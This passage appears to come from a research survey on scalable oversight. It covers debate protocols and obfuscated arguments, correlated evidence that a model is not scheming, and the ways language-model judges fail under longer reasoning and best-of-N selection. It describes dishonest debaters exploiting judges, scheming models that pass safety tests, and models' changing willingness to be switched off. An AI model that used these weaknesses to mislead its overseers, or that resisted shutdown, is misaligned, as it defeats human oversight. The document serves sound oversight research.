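Bob can also use these probabilities to defeat a true claim. Suppose the main claim needs all ten sub-claims to be true, and they are. A dishonest Bob can again say that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. His verdict on the main claim is wrong, but he is off by only 0.1 on each sub-claim, so Alice has little to expose. An honest Bob would give the same probabilities against the obfuscated argument.

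Stability measures how exposed an argument is to this trick. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main answer has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. This must hold even if the errors occur in the most damaging combinations. A lower ρ is better. The table applies the definition to three kinds of argument, assuming every node in the tree has the same structure.

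| How the claim depends on its parts | ρ | Largest possible error after five levels, if each leaf has a 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts must hold | 3 | 24% |
| All three parts hold, but any two would be enough | 1.5 | 0.8% |
| A majority of many studies is needed, and two-thirds are in favour | 4 | 100% |

In the last case, from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 60 of 90 studies find that a drug works, so overturning 15 of those 60 removes the majority. If exactly 15 are wrong every time, but which 15 varies, each favourable study has only a one-in-four chance of being wrong, yet the verdict always fails. Overturning any single study would not change the result, so the total influence used to explain P-games would not capture this risk.

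The value of ρ also determines how useful debate is for training. With three sub-claims per question and ten levels, Bob would find a single flaw by guessing about once in 59,000 debates. With a ρ of 1.5, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is proportional to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. But when every part of an argument must hold, as in most long mathematical proofs, ρ equals the number of parts and this advantage disappears. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical sub-claims with Lean and using debate for claims that rest on empirical evidence.

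Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, reported a proof that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the judgments at the bottom. The proof uses von Neumann's method of correcting errors by majority vote. They left open how often such evidence exists and whether a person can tell that three pieces of evidence are independent. Their version of the protocol used an earlier definition of stability that contained a mistake. The July 2026 revision of the main paper corrected the definition and the theorem.

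### How far this solves the problem

Barnes praised the mathematics but did not think the protocol should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. In the discussion with Brown-Cohen and Irving, she wrote that it does not solve the examples in her original post. An overseer could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but would then also lose the sound arguments that look the same. Prover-estimator debate still rejects those sound arguments when they are unstable.

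Irving agreed with her. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, asked why the result shouldn't change people's minds, since many may not have realised that obfuscation can only keep true claims from being accepted. The disagreement seems to be mainly about what the problem was. The theorem is real progress for someone who feared that obfuscation would let false claims through, but it changes little for someone who wanted to use the long, fragile arguments that experts often have.

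Barnes saw two ways debate might still work. First, obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument instead. Her own honest debaters might have done better by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Second, a better protocol might recognise when debaters understand an argument well enough that they would have found any flaw.

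Another participant asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same knowledge and heuristics, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger model, she may be able to make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

The first attempt to train models this way did not get far enough to test these questions. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small language models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate questions about long passages of text. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed its behaviour. A sample debate from a larger model contained sub-claims that were barely related to the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through training. But the trees were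 shallow, the models were weak, and none of the tests involved obfuscated arguments, so the failure is weak evidence about how stronger models would do.

### A judge who is wrong in unknown places

All of this assumes that the human at the bottom answers correctly. UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists "good human input" and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate conditions. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Alice could exploit that bias because she writes the sub-claims. Irving acknowledged that systematic errors of this kind could make a debate unsafe even if the debaters explored the entire tree.

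Irving's proposed defence, published by UK AISI, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of questions, but nobody knows which ones. Alice defends a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Before the debate, Bob chooses a set of questions, up to a share ε of the total. If the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose there are 100,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%. Bob can overwrite 1,000 answers, which is enough to correct every mistake the judge makes. If Alice's argument works only because of those mistakes, she loses. But Bob can also overwrite correct answers, so a true claim that depends on a chain of 50 answers also loses. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that still works whatever errors occur in a fraction ε of the answers.

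Bob can't list thousands of questions in advance, so Irving suggested saving a copy of Bob at the start. Whenever a question comes up, the saved copy decides whether to overwrite the answer and is then reset. Testing the copy on a sample of questions shows whether it stays within its limit. But the copy may have to work out a lot in advance, and Irving did not know how to avoid this.

The main difficulty is deciding which questions to count when measuring the judge's error rate. A judge might be right about 99% of the questions people normally ask, but debaters who train to win could learn to end most debates on unfamiliar statistics, where she is wrong more than half the time. If those unfamiliar questions made up less than 1% of ordinary ones, Bob could overwrite the answers to all of them, and sound arguments that relied on those answers would lose too.

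Developers could instead measure ε on the questions that come up in debates, since they can record those. But they would still have to assume that the judge is rarely wrong about these questions. The mix of questions would also change as training continued, so an error rate measured early might not hold later.

A commenter on Irving's proposal made a similar objection. In the commenter's example, the judge always knows whether a computer program will halt or run forever, and the debate is about one particular program. Because ε is a share of all possible programs and only a tiny fraction of them are relevant to the debate, Bob can overwrite every answer that would help Alice. She can then win only if she can prove her claim without the judge. The commenter asked whether Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question. In the version with a saved copy he does, because the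 protocol makes the copy after the question has been set.

The commenter also asked how anyone could choose ε when there are no correct answers to compare with the judge's. One suggestion was to have larger teams with more time and expertise check a sample of her answers. Another was to be as cautious as practical by raising ε until debate stopped being useful and then lowering it slightly, but this provides no evidence that the judge's real error rate is below ε.

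### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

Debate is meant to expose false steps, but a conclusion can be wrong even when every step below it is correct. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem for AI systems that research the safety of their successors. In its hypothetical example, ten papers each give evidence that a new model isn't scheming, or secretly pursuing a goal of its own. Together they make scheming very unlikely if they are independent, but they provide much less reassurance if all ten rely on the same questionable theory of how models behave.

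Suppose that, before anyone reads the papers, there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming. An honest model would pass every test, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the tests are independent, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is wrong in a way that lets a scheming model pass all ten. The same ten passes then reduce the chance only to about 17%, and a hundred more papers based on the theory would not lower it further.

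Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of such correlations. AIs that do research and have the same weights and training data share errors, human reviewers share biases, and papers in one field share methods and assumptions. The correlations may also change suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at once. Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but it would require trusting someone to choose them.

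They argue that methods for scalable oversight, including debate, can't yet combine correlated probabilities properly. A debate that goes down to any one of the ten papers will end at a sound paper. The rules Barnes and Christiano used let a debater challenge the step that combines the answers, so an honest debater could attack the assumption of independence if she noticed what the papers have in common. Prover-estimator debate lets Bob express correlations between sub-claims at one node, since he gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims. But ten papers already have 1,024 combinations, and a real safety assessment might draw on hundreds of papers.

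### Letting the advisers settle it

Some researchers have tried having the models cooperate instead of compete. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong models discuss expert-level questions on which exactly one of them had the right answer. The models had up to five turns to look for the point their disagreement depended on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then read the discussion and gave a verdict.

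The table compares this method with debate and with showing the judge two independent arguments. The last column averages two judges' results on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the advisers.

| Method | Average accuracy overall | Accuracy on the hardest test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% | 16.0% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% | 57.4% |
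| Debate | 49.2% | 39.5% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% | 38.1% |
| Better adviser alone | 64.6% | 63.6% |

On every question, one of the two advisers was right, so choosing between their answers at random would have given 50% accuracy, and debate did no better overall. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 12.9 percentage points, but always taking the generally better adviser's answer would have done slightly better still.

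Discussion lowered the judges' accuracy on the hardest test, from 57.4% when the advisers did not interact to 38.1% after the advisers had tried to resolve their disagreement. In most of these cases, the adviser with the right answer gave it up. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, much as with Koriat's students, because the models were often highly confident when they kept or adopted a wrong answer.

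The judge offered almost no protection against these traps. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of questions, and GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer in 605 of 607 such cases. The method therefore depends almost entirely on the advisers, whom Jiang and colleagues assume to be honest. It helped most when the judge was weakest. With stronger judges, which could follow the arguments themselves, debate did about 3 points better than this method.

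## Language-model judges given more time to think

An overseer can add deliberation without a tree or a pair of debaters by letting one model think longer before it gives a verdict, having it score the same work many times, or having it choose among more candidates.

### Longer reasoning on questions with a distraction

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) gave nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek 2,500 counting questions with irrelevant details. One question begins "You have an apple and an orange", continues with irrelevant statements about probabilities, and ends by asking how many fruits you have, which is two. In other tasks, the distraction was program code, or the models had to predict students' grades from their habits or solve logic-grid puzzles.

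The researchers varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In one setup, they asked for a particular reasoning budget, with instructions ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink" or, for OpenAI's models, from low to high effort. In the other, they left the length up to each model, collected five answers to every question, and sorted them by length of reasoning. The table shows how the performance of three of the models changed as reasoning grew longer.

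| Task | Researchers set the budget | Model chose the length |
|---|---|---|
| Counting, with irrelevant probabilities | Claude Opus 4 fell; o3 and DeepSeek R1 held steady | Opus 4 and R1 fell; o3 fell slightly |
| Counting, with irrelevant code | Opus 4 fell; o3 improved; R1 held steady | Opus 4 fell; o3 and R1 had no clear trend |
| Predicting grades, with no examples | Opus 4 and R1 got worse; o3 had no clear trend | Mostly no clear trend |
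| Logic-grid puzzles | Mixed | All three fell |

Some of the drops were large. Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% on the first task. R1 fell from 70% to 30% when the question contained five distractions and it chose how long to reason. The written reasoning often reached the simple answer partway through and then returned to the distractions.

Grade prediction went wrong in a similar way. Study hours predicted students' grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. With little reasoning, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours closely, but with more reasoning they depended increasingly on sleep and stress, which predicted grades less well. Showing the model 8 or 16 other students with their grades largely fixed this.

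Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find cases where longer reasoning reduces accuracy. On ordinary arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences added, accuracy stayed high however long the models reasoned. The results therefore show that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, but not how often it does.

The right-hand column of the table has another possible explanation. A model that gets stuck on a question will probably think for longer and also be more likely to answer wrongly, so the extra thinking may not be what causes the error. Comparing answers to the same question rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but it doesn't rule out this explanation. The results from budgets set by the researchers are better evidence, and they show a less consistent decline in accuracy. The decline is clearest for Opus 4, whose accuracy on both counting tasks fell in both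 setups.

Longer reasoning can also change a model's opinions. Gema and colleagues asked models how they felt about being switched off. As the reasoning budget grew, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47%, while o3's share rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend.

### Scattered mistakes and repeated mistakes

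Longer reasoning may also change the balance between random and systematic error. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models the same questions at least 30 times each and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias, the systematic part of the error, is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance, the random part, is how much its answers scatter around that average. The questions came from tests of science and general knowledge, software repair, and attitudes relevant to AI safety.

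Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer. Models reason longer on harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the mistakes in the longer half varied considerably more.

This seems to conflict with the distraction experiments, where longer reasoning lowered accuracy and, in the grade predictions, pushed the answers in a consistent direction. The tasks probably explain the difference. If a question contains a misleading detail, a model that reasons longer has more chances to be misled by it, and different attempts will make the same mistake. There are many ways to get an ordinary exam question wrong, so long attempts end in different answers. This is a guess, because Gema and colleagues did not split their errors into bias and variance.

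When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias did not change.

They also found that asking for more reasoning generally improved accuracy and made mistakes slightly less scattered, except in Sonnet 4. So an overseer may benefit from letting a judge reason more, while still being suspicious of any verdict that takes far longer than the judge's other verdicts on the same question.

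Two more papers describe accuracy that rises and then falls. In *Does Thinking More Always Help?*, prompts such as "Wait" made models continue reasoning after they would have stopped. Accuracy improved at first and then declined, and the paper attributes this pattern to growing variance. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues found that extended reasoning was associated with abandoning correct answers.

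### Whether newer models still do this

There appears to be no published rerun of the fruit questions on the strongest models of late 2026. The closest tests still find harm. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) added misleading material to four benchmarks, and longer reasoning went with lower accuracy on all four, for every model tested. Without the misleading material, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on two of the four. The experiment sorted answers by length, so it can't show whether longer reasoning caused the errors or was a symptom of whatever did. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) avoids that problem by switching thinking on and off. Models had to ignore instructions that appeared inside a reference text, and thinking made Alibaba's Qwen3 models worse at this, up to a size of about 32 billion parameters.

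On work without planted distractions, newer models mostly gain from thinking, and then the gains run out.

| Test | Model | Less thinking | More thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging scientific ideas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.7% | 41.2% |
| Judging scientific ideas | GPT-5.2 | 17.9% | 40.1% |
| Judging long videos, minimal to low | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 51.7% | 59.2% |
| Judging long videos, low to high | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 59.2% | 59.7% |
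| Questions about office documents | GPT-5.5 | about 59% | about 60% |

The first two rows come from *Proof of Time* (2026), which limited how many messages a model could use. Some models did slightly worse with the largest limit than with the middle one. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, fell from 55.6% to 53.6%. The video figures are from *PlaylistEval* (2026), and the last row is from the *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), where GPT-5.5's heaviest thinking setting used about twice the computation of its lightest. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), judges were right 96.5% of the time at their default effort and 96.4% at low effort.

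Models do not always perform best at their highest effort setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), as corrected in June 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort rather than "max". On a difficult coding test, the same model family's score kept rising up to the highest setting, from about 11.5% to 30.9%, according to figures Digital Applied (2026) took from the card. The software company Latitude describes a code-review trial of Claude Opus 5 in which the model's complaints were more precise at a very high setting, but it caught fewer of the known faults. This is a second-hand report of one trial, but that tradeoff would be bad for an overseer who worries more about approving flawed work than about false alarms.

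The effect therefore persists where the material contains something that could mislead the judge. An overseer can't assume that her material contains nothing misleading, because a system trained to win her approval may learn to include it.

### When reasoning makes a better judge

Switching reasoning on can help small judges a great deal. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested small Qwen3 models on picking the better of two responses, with and without written reasoning. These are the results for the largest model, with 4 billion parameters.

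| Method | Difficult conversations | Safety | Reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
| Several verdicts combined | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| A written list of criteria | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| Written reasoning | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Combining several verdicts tripled the computation and gained less than two points in each column. Reasoning took between 1.5 and 2.5 times as much computation as a plain verdict and gained up to 19 points, presumably because it lets the judge work through a problem it would otherwise guess at. Reasoning also made the judge harder to mislead. When the researchers padded the worse response with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83% with reasoning and 74% without.

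Safety was the exception, where a list of criteria did better than reasoning, perhaps because the right verdict depended on a policy that the judge could not work out for itself. Reasoning improved the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, by about 19 points on ordinary conversations and on reasoning problems, but by about two points or less on safety and difficult conversations, where the model stayed below 50%.

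In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on three sets of judging tasks. Reasoning improved accuracy most in mathematics and coding. On safety and knowledge questions the gains were small, and in some cases reasoning lowered accuracy. Looking at individual cases, the researchers found that reasoning helped when a judge had to check steps, added nothing when the better response was obvious, and hurt when it led the judge to consider irrelevant details.

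The reviewer of the flood barrier could meet all of these in one report. A judge that works through the load calculations line by line may find an error that skimming would miss. More thought won't help it decide whether the report includes a materials certificate, since it only has to look. If she asks whether a test result meets the standard, and it plainly doesn't, a judge given more time might start to weigh the laboratory's reputation and the quality of the prose, and abandon the correct answer.

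Zhang and colleagues found these patterns by reading cases after the fact, so the patterns explain the results better than they predict new ones. The patterns do fit the counting experiments, which had no steps to check and plenty of irrelevant material to consider. Both studies of judges compared some reasoning with none, and neither tested what happens when a judge that already reasons is told to reason for much longer.

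### Choosing the highest of many scores

Suppose ten reports all deserve a 6, and a judge scores each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest score will average about 7.5, or about 8.5 with a hundred reports. Since the reports are equally good, the winner is the one whose score has the largest upward error. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) makes the same point about using the highest of several judges' scores for one item. If the judges share the same bias, the highest score comes from the judge who made the largest upward error.

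When the candidates do differ in quality, the winner is usually better than average but not as good as its score implies. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this gap, based on earlier work on the optimizer's curse. If 40% of the variance in scores reflects real quality, then on average only 40% of the winner's lead over the mean is real. A report that scores 9 where the average is 5 probably deserves about 6.6.

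An overrated winner can still be the best choice available. A larger pool makes the choice worse only if bad candidates are overrepresented at the very top of the scores. Suppose half of all reports are sound, and the judge gives each of these a 7. Another 48% are flawed and get a 4, and the remaining 2% contain a flaw that fools the judge completely and get a 10.

| Reports to choose from | Chance that the highest-scoring one is sound |
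|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 73% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 16 | 72% |
| 32 | 52% |
| 64 | 27% |

This judge would do well on most tests, since it ranks the sound report above the flawed one in 96% of pairs. It helps a lot when choosing among five candidates. Among 64, at least one flawed report will probably fool it, and it will always pick such a report.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out which kinds of error lead to this. When a judge gives a report an extremely high score, either the report is excellent or the judge has made a huge mistake. If errors follow a bell curve of the same width for every report, huge mistakes are so rare that excellence is the better explanation, and a larger pool of reports keeps helping. If very large errors are more common (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), an extreme score eventually becomes almost no evidence of quality, and choosing the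 highest-scoring of many reports becomes no better than choosing at random. It can become worse than random if the judge's errors vary most on bad reports. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) likewise finds that bell-shaped errors can do harm when the scores of wrong answers vary widely.

Gui and colleagues then tested 13 scoring models on five sets of questions, with 32 candidate answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was no worse than average. All six exceptions were on a programming test. In three of them, adding candidate programs lowered accuracy from the second one on, and by 32 candidates it had fallen by 8 to 17 points. In a fourth, accuracy peaked at two candidates and then fell 6 points. The collapse in the invented example is therefore possible but was not typical. A judge's ordinary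 accuracy at ranking pairs also predicted these failures nearly as well as a measure designed for the purpose, so the 96% judge in the example is probably unusual.

A judge that only passes or fails each candidate has a milder problem. Suppose 10% of answers are right, and the judge passes 80% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones. Then 8% of all answers are right and pass, and 4.5% are wrong and pass, so a passing answer is right 64% of the time. Adding candidates makes it more likely that at least one passes, but the chance that a passing answer is right stays at 64%. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) concludes that, in general, wrong approvals limit how accurate the search can be, while wrong rejections only make it take longer.

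The ceiling is lowest on problems the model rarely solves, which is where an overseer most needs help. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) points out that when a model fails repeatedly before producing an answer that passes, that answer is more likely to have been passed by mistake. If a judge passes every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, the share of passing answers that are wrong is about 5% when the model solves the problem in half of its attempts, but about 83% when it solves the problem once in a hundred attempts.

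Votes offer some protection against a single overrated answer, because it can't win unless other attempts reach it too. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, collected 128 solutions to each problem in a 2025 mathematics competition and compared ways of choosing from random sets of 32. Choosing a solution at random gave the right answer 51.9% of the time, compared with 60.8% for choosing the highest-scoring solution, 66.6% for choosing the most common answer, and 69.1% for a method that combined votes with scores.

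### What repeated scoring can't repair

An overseer could respond to unreliable scores by having the judge score everything again and averaging the results. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this helps when a model judges its own solutions. If the judge could always pick out a successful attempt when there was one, making five attempts instead of one at each task in Terminal-Bench 4, a set of computer tasks, would raise the success rate by 13 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 21 for Claude Fable 5.1.

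Take one correct solution and one incorrect one. Let Z be 1 if the judge gives the incorrect solution a score at least as high as the correct one's, and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that Z is 1. The ranking error for this pair is the average of Z, which is p. Since Z is always 0 or 1, Z² equals Z, and the average of Z² is therefore also p. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so the variance of Z is p − p², or p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

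p = p² + p(1 − p)

The ideal value of Z is 0, so p² is the squared bias and p(1 − p) is the variance. Averaging each over all pairs of a correct and an incorrect solution splits the judge's total ranking error into these two parts. A pair the judge gets wrong half the time contributes 0.25 to each part, while a pair it gets wrong every time contributes 1 to the squared bias and nothing to the variance.

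An invented example shows how averaging affects the two parts. In nine out of ten pairs, the judge scores the correct solution 1 point higher on average. In the tenth, it overrates the incorrect solution, which scores 1 point higher on average. The gap between the two scores varies from one round of scoring to the next, with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| Rounds averaged | Squared bias | Variance | Bias as a share of all error |
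|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3% | 21.3% | 38% |
| 4 | 9.3% | 13.3% | 41% |
| 16 | 9.6% | 2.2% | 81% |
| 64 | 10.0% | under 0.1% | nearly 100% |

Averaging is well worth doing because it cuts the total error from 35% to 10%. The squared bias falls at first because even pairs the judge usually ranks correctly contribute a little to it, and averaging removes that contribution. But averaging also makes the judge more consistent about the tenth pair, raising its error rate there from 69% to 100%.

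Buvanesh and colleagues found much the same pattern in real models. They had two fairly small models, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B, write 128 solutions to each of several mathematics, programming and puzzle problems and then score them. Variance kept falling with more rounds of scoring. Between 10 and 20 rounds it dropped by 19% to 28%, while the squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. By extending the curves, the researchers estimated that this share would eventually reach 91% to 99%.

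A high share is partly a result of averaging, since almost any judge's remaining error will be bias once it has averaged enough scores. The bias also levelled off well above zero, which is more telling. With the best scoring method, the chosen solution was right 14 percentage points less often than a perfect chooser's would have been. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, and eight attempts per task, the gap was still 9 points.

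This also resolves an apparent conflict with Hägele and colleagues, who found that mistakes after long reasoning are mostly variance. They examined single answers, while Buvanesh and colleagues examined averages, and averaging removes most of the variance.

### Scoring candidates side by side

The bias varied with the scoring method. Buvanesh and colleagues propose SCORPIO, which shuffles the candidates into random groups of four, has the judge score each group together, then repeats with new random groups. Its best accuracy on mathematics and puzzles was 2 to 7 points higher than the best earlier method's. On programming problems, the methods reached about the same accuracy.

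One mathematics problem shows why comparing solutions can help. The task was to find the smallest possible value of xyz, given some equations about positive numbers. The answer is 1/576, but a solver who assumes that all three numbers are greater than 1 finds only 576. Of the model's 128 solutions, 45 gave the right answer and 67 gave 576, so a vote would have picked 576. The judge scored one of the wrong solutions 20 times in isolation and gave it 10 out of 10 in 19 of them. When the judge scored the same solution 20 times in random groups of four, it gave the solution a 1 or a 2 in 17 of them. In the group the researchers quote, another solution gave 1/576, which led the judge to consider whether the numbers could be less than 1.

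Scoring that solution alone another hundred times would have produced another hundred tens, or close to it. Comparing it with other candidates gave the judge something to check, but this works only if at least one candidate avoids the mistake. Larger groups aren't always better. On the programming problems, groups of eight had more bias than groups of four, perhaps for the same reason that a single judge struggled with long checklists in Akinwande and colleagues' experiments.

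The researchers also compared random groups with a tournament, which repeatedly matches candidates with similar scores. The tournament's rankings were less consistent, since close matches are harder to judge, but they were less biased on programming problems.

### A larger pool that made the answers worse

In Recursive Self-Aggregation, a model reads small random samples of its own solutions and writes new ones that combine and improve on them. The new solutions become the pool for the next round. Buvanesh and colleagues ran ten rounds on programming problems with GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy improved from round to round, but a pool of 128 solutions finished 6 points less accurate than a pool of 8, despite using about 16 times as much computation.

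They traced part of the decline on one problem to responses that tried to call an outside tool. The instructions asked for a complete program, and the test didn't allow tool calls. These responses made up 5.8% of the first pool of 128. The model read them when writing other attempts and copied the tool calls, and by the last pool they made up 40%. They stayed rare with a pool of 8. One likely reason is that a pool of 8 would contain no such response about 62% of the time, leaving the model no tool calls to copy.

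This is a small, measured case of the attractors that worry critics of iterated amplification, in which reading a certain kind of answer makes a copy more likely to write another of that kind. It also shows that a larger pool can do damage without scoring errors, since the method didn't score solutions and was equally likely to pass on any of them.

The remedy was to score the whole pool in random groups after each round and let only the better half into the next. On that problem the tool calls almost disappeared and accuracy rose from 40% to 87%. Across the programming problems, larger pools now gave better answers than smaller ones. The scoring could be biased and still achieve this, as long as it marked down obviously unusable responses often enough to keep them from multiplying. A subtler flaw that the judge scores highly would presumably spread faster.

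### Bringing in a different judge

A model that has overthought a question can't easily correct itself by reviewing its own answers. In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) recorded Qwen3-8B's preferred answer partway through its reasoning and its final answer. When these differed, they showed the model both, unlabelled and in balanced order, and asked it to choose. It picked the later answer more than 95% of the time. Where only the earlier answer was right, it chose correctly in 6.7% of cases on one test and in none on another, and it was almost completely confident in its wrong choices.

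Shen and Yao also give a condition for when more votes help on questions with several possible answers. Let p be the average chance that a vote is right, and let κ be the share of wrong votes that go to the most popular wrong answer. More independent votes favour the right answer if

p − κ(1 − p)

is above zero, and favour the popular wrong answer if it is below zero. A model that is right 40% of the time will win by voting if half of its wrong votes agree (0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1) and lose if nine-tenths of them do (0.4 − 0.54 = −0.14). Sampling the same model again changes neither number. In their data, wrong answers from one model tended to cluster, and did so more in larger models and in models trained to reason.

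Their remedy keeps the model's answer if its earlier and later answers agree. If they differ, which happened on about 17% of questions, three other models solve the question without seeing either answer, and their votes decide. For the smaller of two models, this raised average accuracy over seven tests from 70.8% to 73.8%. Some of the gain may come from the outside models' greater ability, since some of them were much larger.

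Buvanesh and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B judge programs written by Qwen3.5-4B. The chosen program was right 71.6% of the time, compared with 57.0% when Qwen3.5-4B judged its own work, but the same doubt applies here because GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model. Gemma-4-E4B is a fairer test of whether using a different model helps in itself, because it had about as much bias as Qwen3.5-4B on these programs. Those two judges disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, and each was right in roughly half of the disagreements. An overseer would gain little by replacing one with the other, but she could look more closely at the pairs they disagree on, though she would still miss pairs that both rank wrongly.
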